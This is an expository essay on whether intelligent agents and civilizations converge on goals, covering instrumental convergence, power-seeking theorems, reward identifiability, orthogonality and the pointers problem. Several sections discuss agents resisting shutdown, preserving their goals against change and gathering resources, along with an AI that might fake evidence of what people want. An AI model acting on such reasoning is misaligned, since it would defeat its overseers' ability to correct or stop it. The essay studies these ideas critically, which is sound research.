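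Such a person seems open to exploitation. They might exchange the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither exchange goes against their preferences, but the two exchanges leave them a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the person refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. If the agent knows in advance what trades are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences, the policy never requires it to act against its preferences.

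Gustafsson rejects policies of this kind, holding that only the options still available should guide a choice and that an egg the agent gave up earlier is a sunk cost. Given this principle and several others, Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which an agent with incomplete preferences has to pay for something it could have kept for free.

Gustafsson may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley has the stronger case about which agents will exist. An agent that remembers what it has turned down avoids the loss, so the threat of that loss would not lead competition or training to remove its preferential gaps. But the policy makes the agent's behaviour look more consistent over time. After the first exchange, it refuses the egg minus a dollar, as it would if it considered the egg and the album equally good.

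### Several drives in one agent

Preferential gaps arise naturally in an agent with several drives. Suppose an agent has one drive for food and another for safety, and acts only when doing so leaves neither drive less satisfied. It will refuse to exchange food for safety or safety for food, and no single utility function over the two describes its choices. Wentworth once argued that such an agent need not be doing anything wrong. His example was an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, rather than trade it for the other.

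*Why Not Subagents?* retracts this argument, contending that the agent could do better by its original standards if it committed in advance to more complete preferences. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two opportunities arises. One adds 3 units of food and removes 1 unit of safety, while the other adds 3 units of safety and removes 1 of food. Under the veto rule, the agent refuses both and gains nothing. If it commits beforehand to accept whichever arises, it can expect to gain 1 unit each of food and safety (half of 3 minus half of 1). It then behaves as if it had one utility function that gave food and safety equal weight.

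This reply is convincing against the veto rule, but less so against incomplete preferences in general. Under Thornley's policy, an agent may accept either opportunity without first changing its preferences. The bargain also requires drives that can foresee the opportunities and keep their promises. Many different weightings would have benefited both drives, so even if two civilizations both produced agents with a single utility function, those agents' drives could have agreed on quite different weightings.

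Capable agents should therefore converge on avoiding obvious and repeated losses. It is much less certain that they would all have complete preferences, and an agent that behaves consistently may still have several drives. This fits Kulveit and Hadshar's guess that full coherence is often not worth what it takes to achieve.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Omohundro's best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. This goal leads to subgoals that nobody has to build into it. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, improve its own programs and stop anyone from giving it a different goal.

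Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes better technology and four other subgoals, each with exceptions:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still existing then. But software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy.
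- Goal preservation. An agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to achieve them. It might still change them to make a promise believable, for example by coming to value revenge so that others are afraid to attack.
- Better cognition. Clearer thinking usually leads to better decisions, but it costs time and energy. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.
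- Resources. Matter and energy are useful for almost any project. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check again and again that it had made them correctly, if nothing else mattered to it. An agent without cheap ways to acquire or use resources might not bother.

A subgoal can be useful to an agent and still not be worth pursuing. Bostrom moves from what would be useful to what agents will probably pursue, but Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, treats these as separate claims. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes a person who would find a billion dollars very useful but doesn't try to earn it, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a robot that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources on the way. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality,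 and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### Counting end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the thesis. It examines what a perfectly acting agent would do when we don't know its goal.

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single end state, where the agent stays permanently. The other leads to a junction from which it can go to any of three other end states. The reward in each end state is an independent draw from the same distribution, with no ties, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second action is best three times in four, even though the agent's goals don't favour having options.

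Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and γ is the discount factor introduced earlier. The first fraction puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the single end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

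Their main theorem does not require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward is in the single end state in only 6 of these, and the other 18 favour the junction. More generally, the theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another and the two sets do not overlap with each other or with the remaining outcomes. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

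Shutdown is a single end state, so in many such environments avoiding it is best under most rearrangements of the reward function. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player, keeping the rules of movement but discarding the usual scoring. For most reward functions, the player should still avoid the ghosts, because death leads to one final screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open.

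The theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare the reward of the single end state with that of the junction itself, and would choose each half the time if both rewards came from the same distribution. The theorem describes where agents tend to end up, not how they get there. Turner and colleagues give an example in which going to a more powerful state would be a detour for most goals. Their environments have a finite number of states, and their agents see everything and never make mistakes.

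The count also depends on which end states are treated as distinct. If the three end states beyond the junction differ only in the colour of a door, an agent that doesn't care about the colour has two outcomes to compare, and the junction has no advantage. The theorem is therefore good evidence that options matter to agents with many different preferences, but it cannot establish which options a particular kind of agent would care about.

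### Gallow's random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent with random desires. The value the agent gives each possible history of the world is drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, and all the distributions have the same average. Between any two actions, this agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them gains resources. But Gallow finds three biases when there are more than two actions or when one choice leads to another.

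Randomly chosen goals are biased towards actions that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and averages vary less than single values. Suppose an agent must choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and all the values come from the same bell-shaped distribution. The coin toss will be the best choice about 30% of the time, and each certain outcome about 35%. This bias does not obviously favour Bostrom's subgoals. It may even work against the subgoal of improving cognition, since an agent cannot easily predict what it would do if it were cleverer.

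The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can choose either a or b, and changing its desires would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever it now prefers. It compares one outcome (getting a with changed desires) with the better of two others (getting a or b with its present desires). If the three values come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

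The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later, as in the example with four end states. Gallow shows that this differs from a bias towards survival. In one example, an agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but offers the same choice again if it survives. All else being equal, the random agent is much more likely to play than to stay safe, because many more plans begin that way. In replies to critics, Gallow adds that the biases can oppose each other, since an action that leads to more choices may leave more to chance. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis is mostly false, although it contains "some grains of truth".

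Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question the bias that Gallow considers best supported. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal does not fail by its current standards when it neglects that goal. They may well be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that still has a goal can foresee that losing it would make success less likely, and will often act to keep it.

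### Random goals and real agents

The weakest assumption in Gallow's argument is that the values of different histories are independent. Someone who wants only paperclips values two histories equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, however much they differ otherwise. Random desires almost never have this pattern, and would give unrelated values even to two histories that differed only in the position of one grain of sand. Resources are useful when a goal allows more or less of something, as most familiar goals do, so assuming independence probably makes resources look less useful than they are. Gallow answers this sort of criticism by asking which distribution of desires one should use instead.

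Nobody has a good answer, which is a problem for both sides. Turner and colleagues give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but acknowledge that some may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones. Training also rarely produces a perfect policy, even when the result is superhuman. A trained agent might never discover that an extra resource is useful, or might learn to leave it alone.

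Evolved agents are more likely than random ones to value survival, because lineages whose members neglected food or danger left fewer descendants. They will usually want to survive for its own sake as well as to achieve their other goals. Concern for survival would therefore be more reliable among biological aliens than the theorems suggest, but for a different reason. Machines built by these aliens might lack this concern unless survival helped the machines do their tasks.

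The case for common subgoals is strongest for agents that have long-term goals, can plan for them and can easily acquire more resources. A civilization that builds spacecraft probably contains such agents. It may also contain many other kinds of agents, including machines with short tasks and people satisfied with what they have.

### Shared subgoals between civilizations

Two civilizations could compete because they need the same resources, even if neither objects to the other's goals. If one wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and the other wants to cover moons with sculptures, both need energy, and each will want the whole output of any star they both reach. Each might also see the other as a threat to its survival or goals, and Bostrom expects many agents to have a reason to eliminate such threats where possible.

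Whether common subgoals lead to conflict depends partly on whether both sides can have the same thing. Two civilizations can use the same theorem or engineering method without either having less of it, but only one can use a given joule of energy. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents planning for the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they have no formal account of when seeking power takes power away from someone else. Gallow notes that power, in the sense of the ability to reach one's own goals, need not be a fixed quantity that agents divide between them.

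Rivals also change which subgoals are worth pursuing. As Bostrom observes, an agent that starts late may find that others have already claimed everything within reach. Expansion may also not be the best strategy for an agent that suspects there are powerful rivals it cannot see.

Common subgoals would help civilizations understand each other even when their final goals were incomprehensible. Humans who saw an alien machine repair itself, store energy and guard its controls could reasonably guess what it would do next, and would have something to offer it. Minsky expected intelligent aliens to manage scarce resources, and such aliens could understand an exchange of energy for information without knowing what the other side wanted either for. If agents could inspect each other's goals, some might make keeping agreements a final goal, which Bostrom points out would make their promises credible.

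## Final goals, evolved drives and moral norms

The main formal reason to expect final goals to vary more than beliefs is that evidence can correct a false belief but cannot correct a final goal in the same way. For example, two civilizations that traded energy for information would probably agree about the physics involved, even if their final goals differed.

### How shared evidence draws beliefs together

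In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different opinions will eventually make nearly the same predictions if they keep seeing the same evidence and meet one condition. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with two people watching a coin. At first, a sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and an optimist gives it 8/9. After n flips, k of them heads, their probabilities for the next flip are:

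sceptic: (1 + k) / (9 + n)

optimist: (8 + k) / (9 + n)

After n flips, the sceptic's and the optimist's probabilities differ by 7/(9 + n), whichever way the coin lands each time. After 600 simulated flips of a coin that favoured heads, the sceptic's probability was about 0.64 and the optimist's about 0.65.

The theorem covers predictions about the whole future as well as the next flip. It measures disagreement by the event on which the two people differ most:

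d = max |P(event | evidence) − Q(event | evidence)|

In the simulation, d fell from 0.99 to 0.23. It shrank more slowly than the gap for a single flip because it includes very fine questions, such as whether the long-run share of heads will be above 0.64.

The condition is that neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. If one is certain that the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 70%, no sequence of flips will change either opinion, and d stays at 1.

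Limited evidence can also increase disagreement. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2018) describes two experts who give a party a 5/12 and a 7/12 chance of winning an election. After learning who won each party's primary, the first lowers the estimate to 1/3 because he considers the party's nominee weak, and the second raises it to 2/3 because he considers the same nominee strong. Neither has made a mistake. Two civilizations would also see different evidence, since each would know its own planet best. The theorem therefore supports convergence mainly on questions that both can keep testing, such as those in physics and chemistry.

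Suppose the two coin-watchers agree about every probability, but one wants heads and the other wants tails. No flip can show that either is wrong to want that. In the expected utility formula, evidence changes the probabilities of outcomes but not their utilities. Evidence can still change an instrumental goal, because someone who wanted heads only to win a bet will stop caring once they learn the bet is off.

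An agent could instead aim to do whatever is truly good and try to find out what that is. Evidence would then matter, but only because the agent already accepted some standard for what counts as evidence of goodness. Experience also changes what people want for its own sake, as becoming a parent does for many. But the change depends on what the person was like beforehand, so two agents can have the same experience without their goals becoming more alike. If civilizations converge on final goals, the more likely cause is the process that produced the agents or determined which of them survived.

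### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

It is also hard to tell whether two agents have the same goals. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that if the reward is zero everywhere, all behavior is optimal. An observer therefore can't rule out that an agent has no goals.

Less trivial goals can be indistinguishable too. One can take any reward function R and add a bonus that depends on a number Φ assigned to each state:

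R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, and γ is the discount factor. Adding these bonuses is called reward shaping. The agent gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so over a whole sequence of states the bonuses cancel out, except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state.

Suppose an animal at home can go straight to its burrow, or cross a field to an orchard. Its journey ends at the burrow or the orchard. With γ = 0.9, the animals in this table behave identically:

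| Step | Animal that likes fruit | Animal that likes fields |
|---|---|---|
| Home to burrow | 6 | 6 |
| Home to field | 0 | 18 |
| Field to orchard | 10 | −10 |

The trip to the orchard is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the first animal and 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the second, so both choose the orchard over the burrow, although the first enjoys arriving there and the second hates it. The second animal doesn't linger in the field because, under the same formula, it loses 2 for each extra step there.

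*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) first showed that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The only other kind of change that always does this is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

Other differences in goals remain hidden only until circumstances change. If a foraging trip yields berries or nuts equally often, an animal that loves berries and dislikes nuts may make the trip exactly as often as one with the opposite tastes, until the berry crop fails. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe several such ambiguities and note that an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked. An observer can therefore ignore the difference between the two animals in the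 table when predicting their behavior, but not when trying to learn whether they share a motive.

Observing an agent in different environments can help identify its rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that sometimes choose worse actions, but choose the worst ones least often. With five states and three actions per state, there are 15 rewards to work out, but the agent's behaviour provides only ten independent numbers, which leaves five unknown. If the observer also sees the agent in a sufficiently different environment, they can determine the rewards up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

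This method requires knowing how the agent turns its goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that an observer without this knowledge can't infer the agent's goals from its behavior alone. Someone who eats a whole cake may want cake and be good at getting what they want, may want to avoid cake and be consistently terrible at it, or may have no preference and eat automatically. All three explanations fit the behavior. Choosing the simplest doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the competence gives an explanation about as simple as the original.

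Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that cannot come from behaviour alone. People often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally, so they evidently share some of these assumptions. Humans and aliens might not, so a human who watched an alien risk its life for a stranger could not be sure whether this was kindness, calculation or a mistake.

### The orthogonality thesis and moral realism

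Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent agent could, for example, want only to make paperclips. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it could still be true even if natural selection produced millions of species that care about their young.

Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, reject the thesis. They argue that an agent much cleverer than any human would realise that some projects are not worth pursuing. They compare this to evolution, which a brilliant person can deny but few people expect a superintelligence to deny. If they are right, civilizations could converge on goals for the same reason that they converge on physics.

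Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies to two versions of this argument. In one version, intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, so a superintelligence would be good at both. But an agent can reason well about morality without adopting moral goals. Dung points out that a superintelligence with a harmful goal would usually have a reason to preserve it, just as a footballer who wants their team to win has a reason not to start supporting the opponents.

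The other version adds moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. Dung thinks this argument misunderstands what internalism implies. If internalism is true, an agent that feels no motivation to avoid cruelty has not sincerely judged cruelty to be wrong, but this doesn't mean its intelligence will force it to make that judgement. It could still know exactly what cruelty does to its victims and predict which acts people would condemn. Even a sincere moral judgement might motivate the agent less than its other goals do.

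The realists' comparison with evolution also omits a step. The facts of evolution influence scientists' beliefs through the fossils and genes they observe. Expecting convergence on moral goals requires a similar account of how moral facts would change what an agent wants, which moral realism alone doesn't provide.

### Hive-bees, friendship and humour

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people reared under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees. He had hardly any doubt that unmarried women would, like worker bees, consider it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and that mothers would, like queen bees, try to kill their fertile daughters. He still expected these people to have some sense of right and wrong, because he thought any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became intelligent enough. On this view, such species would converge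 on having a conscience, but what they considered right would depend on how they lived.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, also emphasise these accidents of history. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses empathy as its main example. Our ancestors needed to predict each other, and each could use their own brain as a model. They evolved the ability to imagine being someone else, but this imagining was not fully separated from their own feelings, so people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. An agent whose brain was nothing like its neighbours' would have to learn to predict them in another way.

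Yudkowsky and Soares think friendship derives distantly from the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love from mating patterns in a species with two different sexes. These feelings blurred into a general kindness because they evolved before humans could solve the underlying problems by explicit reasoning. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they formed large groups might instead have precise instincts about kinship, or form alliances only with relatives and those whose intentions they had verified. Humour seems even more accidental, since scientists still disagree about what it evolved to do.

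Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this account of empathy is speculative. It is a reasonable argument that aliens need not have our particular mixture of feelings, but weaker evidence that kindness is rare, because raising helpless young or depending on allies could also produce similar feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule this out. They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only about 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us.

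### Why even curiosity has substitutes

Curiosity looks more universal than humour, because any capable agent has to investigate things it doesn't understand. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the supplement, accepts that such an agent must investigate but argues that it can do so without a human-like emotion.

The usual argument for curiosity assumes that an agent either enjoys discovery or never looks for anything new. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a third possibility, which is to estimate how useful a piece of information would be:

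value of information = expected result with the information − expected result without it

Suppose an agent notices an odd patch of ground that has a 2% chance of hiding treasure worth 500, and digging costs 20. Digging would lose 10 on average (0.02 × 500 − 20), so without more information the agent does nothing and gets 0. If a scan would reveal whether the treasure is there, the agent could dig only when it is, and gain 480 in 2% of cases. The scan is therefore worth 9.6 on average. The agent should use the scan if it costs less than that, whether or not the agent enjoys surprises.

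Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without instinctive curiosity could still seek discoveries whose value nobody can calculate beforehand. Instincts can't calculate that value either. A person is very curious about a squawking noise in the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about whether their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution produced these differences based on how useful similar investigations had been in the past. Another mind could study the same history, notice that some kinds of information often turn out to be useful for unexpected reasons, and set aside time to look for them.

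They then ask whether such a mind would choose to add the pleasure of discovery. An agent that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes could correctly predict that, after the change, it would enjoy being curious and never want to change back. But it would refuse, because it would also predict spending some of its resources on enjoyment and making fewer cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a pill that makes people love opening car doors. Opening the door is useful for driving to the shops, but loving it would not make anyone better at shopping.

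They apply the same reasoning to boredom. An agent that wanted tasty cheesecake might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one until the end of time. It would explore as much as was useful without valuing novelty for its own sake.

These arguments make a good case that a competent agent does not need human-like curiosity, but they don't show that selection rarely favours it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that animals probably evolved curiosity because unexpected knowledge is useful, and a small-brained animal can't calculate the value of every possible discovery. A simple drive to inspect new things takes much less computation. Something like curiosity could therefore be common among evolved creatures even if their machines had no use for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a machine might develop its own exploratory drives during training, but doubt these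 would closely resemble ours.

### Natural selection and trained machines

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce unexpected goals, by analogy with natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject this inference. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, directly adjusts all the connections that determine what a network does.

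Barnett and colleagues therefore consider gradient descent more like learning within a human lifetime than like evolution. A child who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too, so in this case the training predicts the result well.

*Human Values Are Contingent* gives a partial answer: culture affects people as it does because of the details of the human brain, so another species would respond differently to the same upbringing. For example, a child may pick up the local view of moneylending partly because evolution made children care about what others approve of. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues answers differently, suggesting that a mismatch may appear only once an agent is capable enough. Evolution gave humans desires that once reliably led them to have children, and people later became clever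 enough to satisfy those desires without doing so.

Barnett and colleagues are right that the two processes differ in how precisely they can shape a mind, which weakens the analogy. But precise control over a network's behaviour in training does not determine its goals, because many goals can produce the same behaviour.

Neither position gives much reason to expect different civilizations' machines to have the same final goals. If training reliably instils what the builders intend, the machines will inherit their builders' values, so their goals will match only if those values do. If it doesn't, their goals will depend partly on accidents of training, which would presumably differ between civilizations.

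### Kinship and repeated encounters

The best case for convergence on values begins with the evolution of cooperation. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself:

r × B > C

C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and B is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness, r, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins in species like ours. If the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains three, selection favours helping a sibling (1.5 > 1) but not a cousin (0.375 < 1). The rule should apply, with or without DNA, wherever creatures inherit their tendencies and those that receive help are more likely than average to share the tendency to give it.

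Unrelated individuals can also benefit from cooperating if they expect to meet again. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

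Now suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another round. One player follows a strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The other player can expect these totals:

- always cooperating: 3 / (1 − w)
- always defecting: 5 + w / (1 − w)
- alternating, starting with defection: 5 / (1 − w²)

| Probability of another round | Always cooperating | Always defecting | Alternating |
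|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 9/10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

Against tit for tat, constant defection scores higher than cooperation only if w is below 1/2, but alternating between defection and cooperation scores higher than cooperation until w reaches 2/3. No other strategy scores higher than the best of these three. With these payoffs, cooperation is therefore stable if w is at least 2/3, which means an average of at least three rounds.

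Cooperation may never start, even if it would be stable once established. If everyone always defects, a single newcomer that plays tit for tat scores 0 in its first round with each partner and does slightly worse than the rest. Newcomers can spread if they meet each other often enough, which is more likely when relatives live close together. Cooperation is therefore a possible and often likely outcome, but converging on it requires repeated encounters and some way of telling who cooperated.

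### Similar behaviour with different motives

Cooperation has evolved in many unrelated lineages. Worker castes evolved separately in ants, termites, some snapping shrimps and a mammal, the naked mole-rat. Vampire bats can starve after a few nights without a meal, and bats that have fed regurgitate blood for hungry neighbours. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson reported in 2013 that how much a bat had helped another was a better predictor than kinship of how much help it got in return. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, eat parasites off larger fish. They prefer the larger fish's nutritious mucus, but the larger fish may chase them or leave if they bite it off.

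These cases are good evidence that evolution often favours cooperation, but not that cooperators share a motive. When cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* begin to starve, thousands of them gather into a single body. Roughly a fifth die to form a stalk, which holds the others up so that they can spread as spores. The cells have no brain and presumably no motives, but their sacrifice benefits others and evolves by the same rules as help between animals. A bat might feed its neighbour out of affection, habit or fear of later refusal, and as with the animals that liked fruit and fields, we cannot infer the motive from similar behaviour.

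An agent's motive for cooperating matters most when cooperation stops benefiting it. An agent that helps only to be helped in return has no reason to continue once its partner can no longer return the help or punish it, but one that cares about its partner may continue. Two civilizations might therefore have very similar rules for trade among equals but treat the helpless very differently.

Independent civilizations are more likely to share norms than motives. A civilization that wanted to calculate pi and one that wanted to cover moons with sculptures would both need to stop their members from stealing tools and breaking agreements. They might invent similar laws, but each would regard them as a means to an end. Honesty would be a final goal only if agents valued it even when it brought no benefit. Selection could favour this in creatures that can't hide their feelings well, because others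 would trust them more, but it could also favour careful liars.

*Alien Axiology* makes a much bolder claim, that intelligent species tend towards cooperation with everyone. It argues that a civilization that exploits weaker ones invites stronger ones to exploit it, so the safest policy is not to abuse its power. This would work only if a stronger civilization noticed how its neighbours behaved and treated them accordingly. Repeated encounters can produce cooperation between partners who can reward and punish each other, but the prisoner's dilemma gives no similar reason to spare someone who can do neither. The essay also readily treats features of human history as universal, predicting that most highly intelligent aliens will be humanoid because walking upright saves energy.

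### Culture, reflection and expansion

A young civilization's values might change greatly before it could travel between stars. Cultural evolution could make civilizations more alike by eliminating those that could not accumulate knowledge, organise large groups or avoid destroying themselves. The survivors would probably have some way of settling disputes and some concern for the future, but they could still have many different final goals.

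Yudkowsky and Soares think that cultural accidents also shape moral norms. They credit Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal status, with an important role in largely ending slavery. This belief may have spread partly because it moved Christians to send missionaries abroad. Without it, moral norms might have developed differently. But impartial concern for everyone also appeared in other traditions. Mozi taught a version of it in China in the fifth century BC. This is evidence that humans reach the idea repeatedly, but they all inherited the same social instincts, so it is weaker evidence that a different species would reach it. It is also weaker evidence that a society with the idea would act on it.

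Reflection might also bring values together. People sometimes change their moral views because of arguments that their former selves would have found persuasive, and some of their disagreements are really about facts. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of leaded petrol. Legislators with very different political ideals could agree to restrict it once they understood that it damaged children's brains, because they already shared a concern for children. Reflection can remove disagreements that come from factual mistakes or inconsistencies, but agents that start with different final goals may reflect perfectly and still disagree.

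Selection among expanding civilizations would have a stronger effect on which values become common. Suppose 99 civilizations stay in their own planetary systems and one settles a million others. The civilization that expanded would then hold more than 99.9% of inhabited systems, so the agents in a randomly chosen system would almost certainly be ones that expand, plan ahead and protect what they have.

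This selection narrows the range of values less than it appears to. Expansion is useful for many final goals, so the pi-calculators and the sculptors could both spread. Selection would eliminate civilizations whose goals kept them at home or that cared too little about the distant future to send out ships, but it would not favor one goal over another if both led to equally fast expansion. If a civilization lost control of its machines, the machines' goals would spread instead of those that evolution and culture had given their builders.

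### The evolutionary debunking reply

Even if these pressures led many civilizations to the same values, this would not show that the values were correct. The reason comes from evolutionary debunking arguments, which Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue that natural selection is like the pill, because it instilled values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

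Convergence does not answer this argument if the same pressure explains every case. Kin selection, as described by Hamilton's rule, would lead creatures on many planets to favour their relatives, but their agreement would be no more evidence of a moral truth than if a pill had caused it. Beliefs about the physical world are easier to defend, because an animal with false beliefs about where a cliff ends is likely to die. Sharon Street, whose debunking argument applies to all our values, sees no comparable reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped anyone reproduce.

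More limited debunking arguments could lead reflective civilizations towards similar values. According to Dale and Saad, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine selfish values but not universal benevolence. If so, very different species might examine their origins, stop favouring themselves and come to care impartially about everyone.

Street concludes instead that moral facts depend on our attitudes, because they result from applying a certain procedure to the attitudes we have. Species that evolved differently could then start from different attitudes and correctly arrive at different moralities, much as countries have different rules of etiquette. Even after learning exactly why evolution made fratricide feel like a sacred duty, one of Darwin's hive-bee people would give up the duty only if something else they valued counted against it.

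## Value pointers and how a goal gets attached to something in the world

An agent can have an accurate concept of something without wanting it. *Two subsystems*, a chapter of Steven Byrnes's online series on brain-like AI (revised in 2026), gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but aren't motivated by the answers. A desire therefore also needs a value pointer, which ties motivation to the concept.

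### Wentworth's pointers problem

People mostly care about things they infer. Someone who wants a friend to be happy treats a smile as evidence of happiness, and does not want a forced smile even if they would never discover the truth. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes human values as a function of latent variables in people's own models of the world. People want the latents themselves to be right, not just their estimates of them. They can even care about things they will never find out, such as whether someone who disappeared ten years ago went on to have a happy life.

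The pointers problem is to work out what these latents correspond to in the physical world or in another agent's model. Sometimes they correspond to nothing. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful agent should do.

Two agents can have this problem even if they make identical predictions. Suppose Alice believes a ghost haunts a tower with two bells. On half of evenings the ghost is happy, and each bell rings with probability 0.8. On the others it is sad, and each bell rings with probability 0.2. Bob thinks the wind rings the bells. On 18% of evenings the wind is strong and both ring, on 18% the air is still and neither rings, and on the other 64% the wind is intermittent and each bell rings with probability 0.5.

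| Outcome | Alice's model | Bob's model |
|---|---|---|
| Both bells ring | 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 34% | 18% + 64% × 0.25 = 34% |
| One bell rings | 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 32% | 64% × 0.5 = 32% |
| Neither rings | 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 34% | 18% + 64% × 0.25 = 34% |

Alice and Bob also agree about what would happen if someone muffled a bell, because neither thinks that one bell affects the other. But no type of wind, or combination of types, occurs on exactly half of evenings, so nothing in Bob's model corresponds to "the ghost is happy". If Alice asked Bob to make the ghost happy, he wouldn't know what to change. He could secretly attach a motor that rings both bells every evening. Alice would then be 94% sure that the ghost was happy, but she had asked Bob to make the ghost happy, not to make her believe it was.

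The theorem about natural latents doesn't help here, because one bell is not enough to reveal the ghost's mood. With four bells, Alice would expect them all to ring on 20.6% of evenings and Bob on 22%, so observation could eventually show that at least one of them was wrong. Pointers are therefore safer for concepts that leave traces in many places. Wentworth expects even an alien with a very different world model to recognise trees, because examining one tree gives information about others.

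The problem affects any attempt to build a machine that learns what people want. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. Most people would not notice a genocide that the pictures left out. If they gave low rankings to worlds with mass graves in the news, the AI might conclude that they prefer killings to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the consequences. The AI couldn't learn everything people value from their everyday choices either, because those choices are no evidence of how much someone values the happiness of people the choices never affect.

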